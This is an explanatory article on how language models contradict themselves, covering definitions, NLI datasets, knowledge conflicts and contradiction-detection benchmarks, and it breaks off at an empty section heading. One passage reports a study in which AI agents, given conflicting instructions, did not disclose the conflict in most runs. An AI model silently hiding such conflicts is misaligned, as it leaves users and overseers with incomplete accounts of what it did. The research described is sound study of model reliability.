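# Self-contradiction in text generated by language models

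## What a self-contradiction is and how to test a text for one

A language model contradicts itself when one text it has written asserts statements that cannot all be true. Suppose that a user asks a model for a short history of a town library (an invented one) and gets this:

> The Calder Street library opened in 1931. A local mill owner had left the town about 4,000 books, and the council built the library to house them. The reading room drew so many visitors in its first winter that the council extended the hours. The library has kept the same front door since it opened in 1934.

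The passage gives two different years for the opening of the Calder Street library, which opened only once. A reader can notice the contradiction without knowing anything about the library or consulting another source. This sets self-contradiction apart from hallucination in general, the usual term for generated content that is false or unsupported, whether or not it conflicts with the rest of the text. The passage alone doesn't show which year is right, or whether either is.

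### How a model produces text

A model writes such a passage one token at a time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, defines tokens as small units such as a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the user's request and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The Calder Street passage would take about eighty of these steps.

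The software usually picks the next token by sampling, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. After the words "opened to the public in", a model might give 1931 a probability of 0.6 and 1934 a probability of 0.3, and spread the rest over other years. A user who sends the same request twice may well receive two different dates.

A model that gives conflicting replies to the same question has disagreed with itself, but neither reply has to contain a contradiction. Researchers often ask a model again to check whether a statement holds up. A conflict found this way is a resampled contradiction, in which one statement is in the text the reader received and the other is only in the extra reply. A self-contradiction requires both statements to be in the text the reader received. The two are easy to confuse, and the rate of one is weak evidence of the rate of the other.

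### Strict and loose contradiction

Aristotle held that nothing can both have and lack the same attribute at the same time and in the same respect. A text contradicts itself in this strict sense only if its claims conflict, not just its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* gives the example of somebody who is a pitcher and not a pitcher, because they throw baseballs but are not a container for beer. A negation may also object only to a choice of words, as in "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen", an example from the encyclopedia's *Contradiction* (2006). People who say this still believe that Volkswagens are cars.

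Computational linguists needed a definition of contradiction that annotators and programs could apply to ordinary prose. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) start from the strict definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if no possible world makes both of them true. This excludes too many pairs that any reader would call contradictory, so for practical work they adopt a looser definition, under which two sentences contradict each other if it is extremely unlikely that both are true at once. For example, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory under the looser definition but not the strict one, since each could have sold the other a boat.

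*Finding contradictions in text*, by de Marneffe, gives the guidelines its annotators used to decide whether two passages are extremely unlikely to both be true. The annotator imagines finding the passages in two documents of about the same date and asks whether both could plausibly be true. The annotator should also be able to state a clear basis for the clash. In one pair, the first sentence reports that a court convicted two men of murdering Shapour Bakhtiar and his secretary, who were found with their throats cut in August 1991, while the second reports that Bakhtiar died in 1989. Both could be true if the bodies lay undiscovered for more than eighteen months, but the pair counts as a contradiction because it is hard to believe that a man with a secretary would go unfound for that long.

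The looser sense depends on likelihood, which comes in degrees. Readers will set the threshold in different places, and any count of contradictions will depend on where they set it. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of synthetic tests for judge models (language models that label the output of other models), shows how far the threshold can move. Its instructions have an assistant subtly contradict an earlier turn of a conversation, for instance by changing "primary factor" to "one of several factors". But a primary factor usually is one of several, so both statements can be true. The change of emphasis may well mislead someone, and there are good reasons to want a tool that catches it, but it is a different fault from giving two opening dates.

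The strict sense is the better definition for text by a single author, as long as the reader takes the sentences in their ordinary meaning. In this sense, a self-contradiction is two or more statements, asserted in one text by one author, that cannot all be true of the same thing under the same conditions. The looser sense is still useful, mostly for deciding which pairs of statements to examine more closely.

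### The same thing, the same event

Under either sense, the statements must concern the same thing or event, since statements about two different things cannot exclude each other. Programs get this wrong. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one putting the diameter of Pluto's moon at about 25 miles and the other putting the diameter of Titan at 5,100 kilometres. The sentences don't contradict each other, even though the numbers differ, because Titan is a moon of Saturn.

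It is harder to tell whether two sentences describe the same event than the same moon, because few events have names. In another of their pairs, one sentence describes five Iraqi soldiers dying on a Friday in a bombing near Beiji, and the other describes three dying on a Saturday when gunmen attacked a convoy near Adhaim. Attacks on convoys in Iraq were so frequent at the time that the sentences most likely describe two different attacks, both correctly. But two sentences that place the assassination of President Kennedy in Texas and in Washington contradict each other, because he could be assassinated only once. The reader needs some sense of how often such events happen to judge whether two sentences describe the same one.

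Under de Marneffe's guidelines, annotators should presume that matching descriptions refer to the same person or thing unless there is evidence otherwise, even when the description is as vague as "a woman". This presumption is stronger within one text by one author. For example, a writer who mentions the Calder Street library twice means the same library both times, unless the writer says otherwise.

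The requirement affects the precision and recall of any checker, human or automatic. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Recall is the share of real cases that the checker flags. If a checker reads 100 texts, of which 10 contradict themselves, and flags 8 texts, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and its recall is 6/10, or 60 percent.

Precision and recall have to be read together. De Marneffe and colleagues tested their program on 800 pairs of texts from a contest in an early form of natural language inference. In that task, a program labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. By their count, 80 of the pairs were contradictory, so a program that flagged every pair would have had a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 10 percent. Their program reached a precision of 55.10 percent and a recall of 32.93 percent when it compared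 every pair. When it first discarded pairs that seemed to describe different events, precision rose to 61.90 percent and recall fell to 31.71 percent. The filter removed several false alarms and about one real contradiction.

### The test

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, wrote the strict sense out as instructions for a judge model. They had built PatternEval, a benchmark of 2,415 prompts that each combine an image with a question, to check models' answers for four faults, and logical contradiction is one of the four. The judge must locate two specific passages, A and B. It may report a contradiction only if all of these conditions hold:

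1. A and B concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
2. They apply under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same way of measuring.
3. They cannot both be true.
4. The writer has neither withdrawn one of them nor offered it as a mere alternative.
5. Both still stand as claims in the finished answer.

A human reader can work down the same list. In the Calder Street passage, A is "opened to the public in 1931" and B is "since it opened in 1934". Both concern the opening of one library. Both use the ordinary calendar, and neither depends on an assumption. A building cannot open for the first time in two different years. The writer takes nothing back, and both dates are still there at the end. The passage contradicts itself. (Somebody determined to rescue it could suppose that the library closed in between and opened again, but nothing in the passage hints at a closure, and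 "since it opened" naturally refers to the first time.)

Requiring the judge to quote A and B helps separate contradictions from other flaws. When a reader vaguely feels that an answer is inconsistent and looks for the two sentences, the problem often turns out to be poor reasoning or muddled order.

Wang and colleagues describe four kinds of contradictory pairs. An answer may reach two final conclusions, as when it identifies a museum piece as a bronze *zun* but ends by calling it a bronze *ding*, a different kind of Chinese vessel. It may give one object incompatible attributes, as when a block in a sliding puzzle is horizontal in the description but vertical in the instructions for moving it. It may give one quantity two values, such as placing a point P at (2,3) and later at (3,2). Or it may derive x = 3, confirm this by substitution, and then give x = 5 as the answer.

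Two more of their examples show where the wording of the definition matters. In one, an answer counts six circles in an image, then lists three on the left and four on the right, seven in all. The totals of six and seven contradict each other. Without the stated total of seven, three statements remain, that there are six circles, three on the left and four on the right. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A checker that compares sentences only two at a time can miss a case like this, which is why self-contradiction is defined by statements that cannot *all* be true. In the other example, an answer calls a function odd and later calls it even. Hardly any function is both, but the function that equals zero everywhere is. Condition 3 holds only because the context presumably rules that function out, so even a mathematical example can depend on how a reader would ordinarily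 understand the text.

### Hard cases

**A correction in mid-text.** Suppose the passage had read: "The library opened in 1931. No, that was the year of the council's vote; it opened in 1934." The writer has withdrawn 1931 as the opening date, so condition 4 fails and there is no contradiction. The answer is still clumsy, and Wang and colleagues would mark it down for showing the reader the model's working. But if the text later describes "the crowds at the opening in 1931", it asserts the old date again and contradicts itself.

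A hedge such as "The library probably opened in 1931, though 1934 is possible" commits the writer to neither year. The judge's instructions treat an object that is "possibly" late Shang, with early Western Zhou not excluded, the same way. A flat statement followed by a hedge is more awkward. If the library "opened in 1931" and, two paragraphs later, "may have opened in 1934", the writer seems both sure and unsure. Wang and colleagues ask for two definite claims, so their judge should let this pass. That seems right for a test of contradiction, although an editor would still want to know how confident the writer is.

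A writer who reports conflicting claims from different sources has not contradicted themselves. In "The mayor dates the opening to 1931; the parish history gives 1934," both reports can be accurate even though both dates cannot be. De Marneffe and colleagues would still mark the pair as a contradiction. In their own example, eyewitnesses said that Jean Charles de Menezes had jumped over the turnstile at Stockwell underground station, while leaked documents suggested that he had walked in casually. They call this an embedded contradiction. Unlike an earlier proposal by other linguists, they count such cases because someone comparing accounts of an event wants to know where they conflict.

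That is a sound reason when the accounts are the subject, but a poor one when the question is whether a writer is consistent. *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer from defective material, includes a witness who tells the police that a car was blue and then signs an affidavit that it was green. The witness has contradicted herself, but a model that reports both versions has not. The model would contradict itself if it stated as fact that the car was blue and later stated as fact that it was green.

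**A change over time** is not a self-contradiction, because condition 2 requires both statements to be about the same time. The library can have had one reading room in 1931 and have three now. Undated statements are harder to judge. De Marneffe and colleagues classify a report that an explosion in Qana killed more than 50 civilians as contradicting a report of 28 confirmed dead "thus far". They observe that many contradictions in real news arise this way, as a death toll rises and reporters learn more. Strictly, both reports can be true, since some deaths may not have been confirmed yet. A model writing a single article does not receive new casualty reports partway through unless it looks something up, so two undated totals for one event are more suspect there than in two newspapers.

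"Some 4,000 books" and "4,112 books" agree, because the first number is rounded. So do the two distances in an example from *RefusalBench*, approximately 120 miles and exactly 121. For this reason, de Marneffe and colleagues had their program represent numbers as ranges, so that it would not flag "over 100" and "200" as a contradiction. But words like "some" and "about" have no exact limits. Nearly everyone will accept 4,112 as "some 4,000" and nobody will accept 7,000, but readers will disagree about numbers in between. Convention settles other cases. People mean ages in whole years exactly, so de Marneffe's guidelines count it as a contradiction when one sentence says a beauty queen is 21 and another says she is 20.

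The test is hardest to apply to fiction. Suppose a model writes a story whose unreliable narrator swears on the first page that she has never set foot in the library and later recalls the view from its window seat. Her statements meet the first three conditions, and she withdraws neither of them. She has contradicted herself, but the model has not, because a story's author does not assert what the characters say.

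But if the librarian's eyes are brown in one chapter and blue in another, and the story makes no use of the difference, the contradiction is the author's mistake. Telling a character's lie from an author's mistake requires reading the rest of the story, to see, for example, whether another character notices the lie or whether it explains a later event. The instructions by Wang and colleagues contain no rule for fiction, which is reasonable for a benchmark of questions about images. A judge model that applied them to short stories could flag characters' lies as well as authors' mistakes.

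### Eight types of self-contradiction

It also helps to know what a contradiction is about, because some types are much harder to pin down than others. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023), a dataset of documents with planted contradictions, distinguishes eight types, and one contradiction can belong to several of them. The examples below follow the paper's, some slightly shortened. The last column gives the result of the strict test.

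| Type | One statement | The conflicting statement | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Zully donated her kidney. | Zully never donated her kidney. | No |
| Numeric | All the donors are aged between 20 and 45. | Lisa, who donates her kidney, is 70. | No, if Lisa is one of these donors |
| Content | Zully gave her kidney to a stranger. | Zully gave her kidney to a close friend. | No, if this is one donation |
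| Opinion | The doctor praised the project as "a breakthrough". | The doctor disliked the project and said it had no impact. | Yes: the doctor may have changed position, or flattered someone |
| Emotion | The rescuers searched for the boy worriedly. | The rescuers searched for the boy happily. | Yes: a team can have mixed or changing moods |
| Relation | Jane and Tom are a married couple. | Jane is Tom's sister. | Yes, in principle: law forbids it and logic does not |
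| Factual | Road T51 was in New York. | Road T51 was in California. | Yes, in principle: a road can cross many states |
| Causal | I slam the door. | After I do that, the door opens. | Yes: somebody may open it again |

Only the negation, numeric and content examples meet the five conditions above as written. The other five are contradictions in a looser sense, some more clearly than others. Almost any reader would call the Jane and Tom example a contradiction. The example of the cheerful rescuers is more doubtful, because the sentence could just as easily be a lapse of tone as a conflict of fact. Li and colleagues use a definition broad enough to fit all eight types, calling a text self-contradictory if it contains ideas or statements that inherently conflict. A count that includes all eight types will therefore be higher than a count of the same texts under the five conditions, so the two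 counts are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues define the factual type by its need for outside knowledge. The reader has to know where New York and California are and that a road in one rarely reaches the other (US Route 6 is an exception), but does not have to look up where road T51 runs. Without such background knowledge, the reader cannot see that the two statements are incompatible. The relation and causal examples also depend on it, for marriage law in one case and how doors work in the other.

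Examples from de Marneffe and colleagues show that readers use background knowledge, without noticing, to recognise a contradiction. In one pair of sentences, police defuse some rockets at a plant where about 100 people are working in the first, and 100 people are injured in the second. These conflict only if the reader assumes that defused rockets do not go off. In another pair, the Channel Tunnel stretches from England to France in one sentence and connects France and Japan in the other. These contradict each other because a tunnel joins only two places. In a third pair, a relief programme buys food from the government in one sentence and a government buys food in the other. These are compatible because any number of buyers can buy food, but their grammatical pattern is much the same as that of the tunnel pair, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart by form alone.

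### Reasoning that the reader may or may not see

Many models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before they answer. This reasoning often contains statements that the answer rejects. Whether the reasoning counts as part of the text depends on whether the reader receives it. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users, though it may show them a summary. Wang and colleagues drop any reasoning that arrives through a separate channel and judge only the response meant for the user.

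That is the right rule for self-contradiction, because a separate trace is a draft, where the model may try 1931 before giving 1934 in the answer. But if the same derivation appears inside the answer and reaches 1931, and the answer then gives 1934 as the result without retracting 1931, it contains two incompatible claims.

A model with no separate channel for reasoning sometimes thinks aloud in its answer. The reader sees this deliberation, so it is part of the text. PatternEval departs from the definition here. Its judge classes exposed deliberation as a fault called chain-of-thought leakage, and also marks a contradiction only if the answer contains a separate conflict elsewhere. This usually makes no difference, because wavering tends to end in a choice, which removes the contradiction. But leaked reasoning can also flatly state two conflicting results and withdraw neither. Such a text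 meets the definition, yet under Wang and colleagues' rule the judge may mark it as free of contradiction. Their contradiction counts will, if anything, be too low for answers that leak reasoning.

### What a contradiction proves

If two statements cannot both be true, at least one of them is false. Exactly one is false when the statements are contradictories, meaning that one is the exact denial of the other, as with "the library opened in 1931" and "the library did not open in 1931". The two dates in the Calder Street passage are contraries, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cannot both be true but can both be false. Both dates could be wrong, for example, if the library opened in 1929.

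Most conflicting claims about dates, numbers, names and places are contraries, which means that they can't both be true but can both be false. Deleting one therefore makes the text consistent but not necessarily correct. Choosing which one to delete takes evidence from outside the text, because neither coming first nor being repeated more often shows that a claim is true.

If two statements contradict each other only in the looser sense, we can't be certain that one of them is false. It is very probable in the example of Sally, John and their boats, but it may not even be probable in the example of the doctor who praised and disliked the project.

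A text can be free of self-contradiction and still be false. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), a paper on how models internally represent statements that cannot be true, notes in passing that a false statement may be internally coherent. A history that dates the Calder Street library's opening to 1934 in every paragraph passes the test even if the library opened in 1929 or never opened. Under the instructions by Wang and colleagues, if an answer calls the animal in a picture a golden retriever throughout and mentions its long golden fur, the judge must record no contradiction, even if the picture shows something else.

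## How it differs from contradiction between separate sources

Computer scientists studied contradictions between pairs of sentences long before language models could write whole articles, and some tools people now use on whole texts grew out of that work. The usual form of the task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a program receives two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the hypothesis on the assumption that the premise is true. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must then be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. If the premise is "The library opened in 1931", then "The library opened before 1950" is an entailment, "The library opened in 1934" is a contradiction, and "The mayor attended the opening" is neutral.

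### Where the sentence pairs come from

Programs learn these labels from examples, many of which come from two large collections, SNLI and MNLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how SNLI was made. Online workers saw the caption of a photograph without the photograph, and each wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". About 2,500 workers produced about 570,000 pairs. Four more people then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. At least three of the five labels matched for 98 percent of these, but all five matched for only 58 percent, even though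 most of the captions describe simple scenes.

The photographs helped annotators decide whether two sentences describe the same event, which was the difficulty with the attacks on Iraqi convoys in the previous section. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two reports of a sinking boat, one placing it in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. If annotators never assume a shared event, they will find hardly any contradictions except between sweeping statements. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both. Since both captions had to describe one photo, workers could usually assume that "the pets" were the two dogs.

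Captions rarely mention time, belief or obligation, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman built MNLI from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Workers read a line and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. MNLI has about 433,000 pairs, and annotators agreed on them about as often as on SNLI's.

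### From a given pair to a whole text

In both collections, a person wrote the second sentence of each pair while looking at the first. Someone checking an article for self-contradiction has to find the conflicting pairs. An article of 40 sentences contains 780 pairs, and nearly all of them are free of contradiction. *CLASH* (2026), a study of contradictions in workplace policies by As Sami, Tang and colleagues, used one set of 1,755 clauses, which makes about 1.5 million pairs.

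In NLI, the premise is stipulated to be true, so a contradiction means that the hypothesis is false. In an article, both sentences are claims by the same writer, and the reader cannot assume that either is true. The contradiction label still makes sense, because if A rules out B, then B rules out A, but the reader cannot use it to determine which sentence to reject.

An article also has a context, which determines what its words refer to. A sentence about dogs in a field and a sentence about pets on a couch contradict each other as captions of one photo, but in a story the dogs may have gone home between the two sentences. Context can also reveal a contradiction. "She was 33 when the library opened in 1931" conflicts with "Marlow was born in 1901" only if "she" is Marlow, which the reader learns from the context.

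In a study of workplace policies, As Sami and colleagues give the example of a rule that a supervisor shall approve all requests, which could mean requests for leave, overtime or purchases. They planted 100 contradictions in a local government's policies and had several models judge suspicious pairs of clauses. Given only the two clauses, GPT-5.1 confirmed 81 of the planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. Given the five clauses on either side of each as well, it confirmed 76 and raised 5. An NLI program that judged the same pairs without the surrounding clauses found 62 and raised 41 false alarms. Much of the benefit came from context that showed a rule had an exception or that two rules applied to different people.

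### Conflicts that need three or more statements

Sometimes no pair of sentences is at fault. Suppose that the history of the Calder Street library includes this passage:

> A hundred people joined in the first week. Forty lived in the town, fifty in nearby villages, and twenty farther away.

The four sentences form six pairs, and an NLI program should label every pair neutral. A total of 100 leaves room for a group of 40, 50 or 20, and the size of one group implies nothing about the size of another. Any three of the sentences can also be true together. Without the last sentence, the ten remaining members could have lived anywhere, and without the first, 110 people could have joined. Only all four together are contradictory, because the three groups add up to 110 people (40 + 50 + 20) and the stated total is 100.

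The sum also relies on the unstated assumption that nobody belongs to two groups. If the groups had been readers of novels, readers of history and readers of poetry, the same numbers would be consistent, since one person can read all three.

An NLI program could catch this contradiction if somebody combined the three groups into one premise and used the total as the hypothesis, but they would first have to know which sentences to combine. The number of possible combinations of two or more sentences grows from 11 for four sentences to over a million for twenty.

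Such a conflict can also be spread over separate documents. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, call this a conditional contradiction. In their example, one document says that the Smith family always vacations in tropical places in winter, another that the Smiths enjoy skiing every winter, and a third that they take only one vacation a year, always in winter. These statements conflict only if the reader assumes that the Smiths don't ski near home. In the paper's formula, the third statement implies that exactly one of the other two is true. That is too strong, because both would be false if the family spent its one vacation in Paris and never skied.

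### One pair of birth years in five settings

Suppose the library's first librarian was Edith Marlow (also invented), and one statement gives her birth year as 1898 and another as 1901. At least one must be wrong in any case, but where the statements appear affects what else the conflict shows and what to do about it. Some of the settings below use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system retrieves documents and puts them in the model's prompt before the model answers.

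| Where the two years appear | What the conflict shows | Who is answerable | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in one answer | The answer contradicts itself. | The model, as the author of both statements | Look up the year and correct the answer. |
| One in the answer, one in a second sample | The model doesn't reliably give one year. The answer may still be consistent, and even correct. | The model, if it stated an uncertain year as fact | Look up the year, or say that it is uncertain. |
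| One in the answer, one in a retrieved document | The answer departs from its source, though the source may be the one that is wrong. | The model, if its task was to report the document | Match the document, or explain the departure. |
| In two retrieved documents | The sources disagree. | The author of the mistaken document; the model only for how it reports the two | Compare the sources and tell the reader that they disagree. |
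| One in a retrieved document, one learned in training | The document is wrong, or the model learned a wrong year. | The document's author, or the developer who trained the model | Follow the document or the learned year, depending on the task. |

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), provides the usual classification of such conflicts, based on whether the model's information comes from context or memory. Context is everything in the prompt, including the user's request, earlier conversation and retrieved documents. Memory is what the model learned in training. A context-memory conflict is between these two sources, and an inter-context conflict is between different parts of the prompt. In an intra-memory conflict, what the model learned is inconsistent, so it gives different answers when a user rewords a question.

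Two retrieved documents that give different years are clearly an inter-context conflict, and a document that disagrees with the year the model learned is a context-memory conflict. A second sample fits intra-memory conflict slightly less well, because it comes from repeating the same question rather than rewording it. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes intra-memory conflict as different responses to similar inputs, which covers both repeated and reworded questions.

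An answer that disagrees with a retrieved document is harder to classify. If the model wrote 1898 because it had learned that date in training, the answer came from a context-memory conflict. But the model may instead have miscopied the document. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), another survey, counts output that deviates from the given input as hallucination, whatever the cause.

The three categories describe where conflicting information came from, while self-contradiction is a property of the answer, so no category is specific to answers that give both years. Any of the three conflicts could produce such an answer. The model may have copied one year from each of two documents, copied one from a document and added the other from training, or drawn both from training. In every case it could also have written 1898 throughout and produced a consistent answer, so counting knowledge conflicts does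 not measure how often a model contradicts itself.

The survey's table of datasets lists *CONTRADOC*, the collection of documents with planted contradictions described in the previous section, under inter-context conflict. That category fits when a model is reading such a document, because both statements are in its prompt, but not when the model has written the contradiction itself.

### When a document disagrees with what the model learned

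Xu and colleagues say that context-memory conflict arises mainly because the world has changed since the model's training or because somebody has put false information into the prompt or the documents. Marlow's birth year can't have changed, so a newer document isn't more reliable just because it is newer, though it might be if a historian had since found her birth certificate. The document's date would matter much more for the name of the town's current mayor.

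Whether the model should follow the document also depends on what the user wants. A user who asks for a summary of an obituary wants the year in the obituary, even if it is wrong. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested whether models can follow instructions about which source to use. They first asked a model each question in several wordings, and counted an answer as learned only if the model gave it every time and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer. When told to ignore the passage and rely on learned knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2 percent of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an implausible passage that disagreed, and 33.7 percent with a plausible one that disagreed. When it was told to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an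 agreeing one. So under both instructions, the model sometimes drew on the source it was told not to use.

Small changes in wording can change which source a model follows. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital. In one model, Qwen3-14B, the share of answers that matched the learned capital differed by 95 percentage points between an ordinary question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". With differences that large, a test with one wording is weak evidence of how the model will treat Marlow's obituary.

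Training a model to handle one kind of conflict can leave it worse at another. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, trained a small model on conflicts between documents and on conflicts between documents and the model's memory, one after the other. They scored how closely its answers matched the reference answers, out of 100. When document conflicts came first, the model scored 70.8 on document conflicts and 77.3 on memory conflicts. In the reverse order, it scored 79.7 and 69.2. It did better on each kind when it was trained on that kind last. Their method mixes the two kinds and trains the model more on whichever provides the weaker training signal, which raised the scores to 82.0 and 83.0.

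### Do models notice when documents disagree?

Documents can conflict even on uncontroversial subjects. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) found that Google can return conflicting pages even for realistic, unambiguous questions.

To test whether models can detect contradictions, Gokul and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet plant them in sets of documents. The model chose a sentence, wrote one that contradicted it, and expanded the new sentence into a paragraph. The researchers added this paragraph either to the same document, which then contradicted itself, or elsewhere in the set, so that two documents conflicted. For conditional contradictions, the model wrote three new documents. The test had 1,867 sets, of which 700 had no planted contradiction, 491 had a self-contradictory document, 356 had a conflicting pair and 320 had a conditional contradiction.

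Four models then judged whether each set contained conflicting information, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The best result came from Claude 3 Sonnet with the instruction, which had a precision of 95.1 percent and a recall of 56.6 percent. It was nearly always right when it reported a conflict, but it missed more than two in five. Its accuracy was 71 percent. Always answering yes would have given an accuracy of 62.5 percent, the share of sets that contained a contradiction, and only two of the eight combinations of model and prompt did better than that.

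All four models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of what a model can do now. The differences between kinds of contradiction may have lasted longer. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.3 70B noticed 89 percent of the conflicting pairs but only 33 percent of the self-contradictory documents. Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are better at comparing documents than at checking one document for consistency. But their prompt asked whether "the documents contain conflicting information", which a model could reasonably take to mean conflicts between documents, so the wording may explain some of the missed self-contradictions.

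The policy study found the opposite. In the local government's policies, the models tested by As Sami and colleagues found 82 to 94 percent of the contradictions within a document and 55 to 59 percent of those between documents. The study's design could explain this. The models judged pairs that an earlier step had picked out, so they didn't have to search. And when the researchers planted a contradiction in a second document, they rewrote it in that document's vocabulary, so the two clauses had few words in common. Together, the studies don't show that either kind is harder to detect in general.

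The conditional contradictions in the test by Gokul and colleagues call for more caution. Two expert annotators checked a sample and found a conflict in only 17 of 40 cases. Gokul and colleagues take this as a sign that the contradictions are subtle, but many of them may not be contradictions at all. In one example, two of the three documents contain the same words about a passionate painter named David, perhaps through a copying error. The third says that David devotes all his time to a single pursuit. All three can be true if the pursuit is painting.

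Planted contradictions may differ from those that people write by accident, so Sami and colleagues also ran their system on real rules. After checking the results by hand, they reported five contradictions, three at the University of South Florida and two in a US Department of Defense personnel manual. For example, one university policy tells staff to report discrimination on the Equal Opportunity Report Form, while another names the Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form for the same report. Each policy makes sense alone, so the university can resolve the contradiction by choosing one form and revising the other policy.

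Another of the five is less convincing. A single regulation says that employees must be in pay status to receive any raise, but it also guarantees that people returning from unpaid leave get the raises they missed. Someone who has returned is presumably back in pay status, so both rules can hold.

### Answers that draw on disagreeing sources

Suppose a system retrieves a parish register that gives Marlow's birth year as 1898 and an obituary that gives 1901. If the model's answer states 1898 as fact in the first paragraph and 1901 as fact in the last, the answer contradicts itself, even though the conflict came from the sources. A footnote after each year would show where the model found it, but the model would still have asserted both years.

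The model can avoid the contradiction by attributing each year to its source, as in "The register gives 1898, and the obituary gives 1901." *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) proposes that a model should recognise a conflict, locate the conflicting passages and give the distinct answers. *Who's Who* (2024) likewise recommends telling users about the conflict rather than letting the model's biases determine what they see.

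The model then has to treat Marlow's birth year as uncertain for the rest of the answer. If the answer gives her age as 33 when the library opened in 1931, it implicitly uses 1898 as her birth year. If it also gives her age as 30 when she became librarian that year, it contradicts itself, although it never states either birth year as fact.

A model may instead pick one year and leave out the other. The answer is consistent, but the reader never learns about the obituary. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, looked for this kind of omission in AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as write text. Each agent received two conflicting instructions, one from its saved memory of a user and one from a file of standard procedures. For example, they might name different servers for the same job. In 89 percent of 1,383 runs, the agent did not disclose the conflict.

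That figure overstates how often a model would hide a conflict in a written answer, because Pandey's agents wrote no text in 98.8 percent of the runs where they acted by calling a tool. In a test closer to the Marlow case, Sun and colleagues gave models two conflicting passages and expected them to acknowledge both answers. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was implausible. A check for self-contradiction would miss many of these failures, because an answer that mentions only one year doesn't contradict itself.

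### Articles with many authors

The definition of self-contradiction requires a single author, but a Wikipedia article may have dozens. *WikiContradiction* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an article about the record producer Tyler Acord. One sentence said he was born in Lakewood, Washington, and another said Renton, Washington. If two editors wrote those sentences, neither contradicted themselves.

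An article written by several people can contradict itself even if none of them did. It presents all its sentences in one voice and doesn't show who wrote which, so readers can't treat conflicting sentences as testimony from different people. Wikipedia's editors use one tag for articles that contradict themselves and another for articles that contradict other articles. *WikiContradict* (2024), a set of 253 conflicts from Wikipedia, records which tag each article carried.

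A jointly signed paper is an easier case, because all its authors are responsible for the whole text. The introduction to *CLASH* says that the system beats two older approaches by 23 to 51 points on a combined measure of precision and recall, while the conclusion says it beats one of them by 41 to 61 points. One range may be left over from an earlier draft, but the paper contradicts itself regardless of which author wrote which sentence.

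To build their dataset, Hsu and colleagues searched old versions of English Wikipedia articles, up to March 2020, for the self-contradiction tag. They found it in 2,321 articles, 1,105 of which had a later version without the tag. They used the tagged versions as examples of self-contradictory articles and the later versions as examples of consistent ones. Experienced editors added most of the tags, so the tags probably mark real problems. But editors haven't checked every article, so an untagged article may well contradict itself.

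The tag also covers sentences that do not meet the strict test for contradiction. Another tagged article was about the pink suit Jacqueline Kennedy wore the day her husband was assassinated. According to one sentence, experts had long questioned whether it was a genuine Chanel or a copy. According to another, a number of sources thought it was probably a copy. Both can be true, since some people may have been confident about a question that others considered open.

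Hsu and colleagues then trained a program on SNLI and MNLI to recognise contradictory sentence pairs, and adapted it to judge articles by the ten pairs it rated most likely to be contradictory. When half of the test articles were self-contradictory, its precision and recall were both about 63 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing. When only one article in ten was self-contradictory, precision fell to 14 percent, so about six of every seven flagged articles were false alarms. To save computing time, the program compared only sentences within the same paragraph, so it could not detect a conflict between a birthplace given in the opening paragraph and one given later.

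## Measuring how often models contradict themselves

A contradiction rate means little without its unit. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, each 1,000 words and 50 sentences long, and five of them contain a single contradiction between two sentences. Then 5 percent of the answers contradict themselves, 0.2 percent of the sentences take part in a contradiction, and the model produces 0.5 contradictions per 10,000 words. If it wrote 10,000-word answers and contradicted itself at the same rate per word, about four in ten would contain at least one contradiction.

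A rate also depends on the prompts and on how contradictions are identified. This is usually done by a judge model, which flags some false contradictions and misses some real ones. Some published rates measure something other than contradictions within the delivered text. The 17.7 percent often quoted for ChatGPT, for example, counts contradictions that appear when text is resampled. Two benchmarks from 2026 do count contradictions within the delivered text, PatternEval in answers to questions about images and ConStory-Bench in long stories.

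### PatternEval: the share of answers

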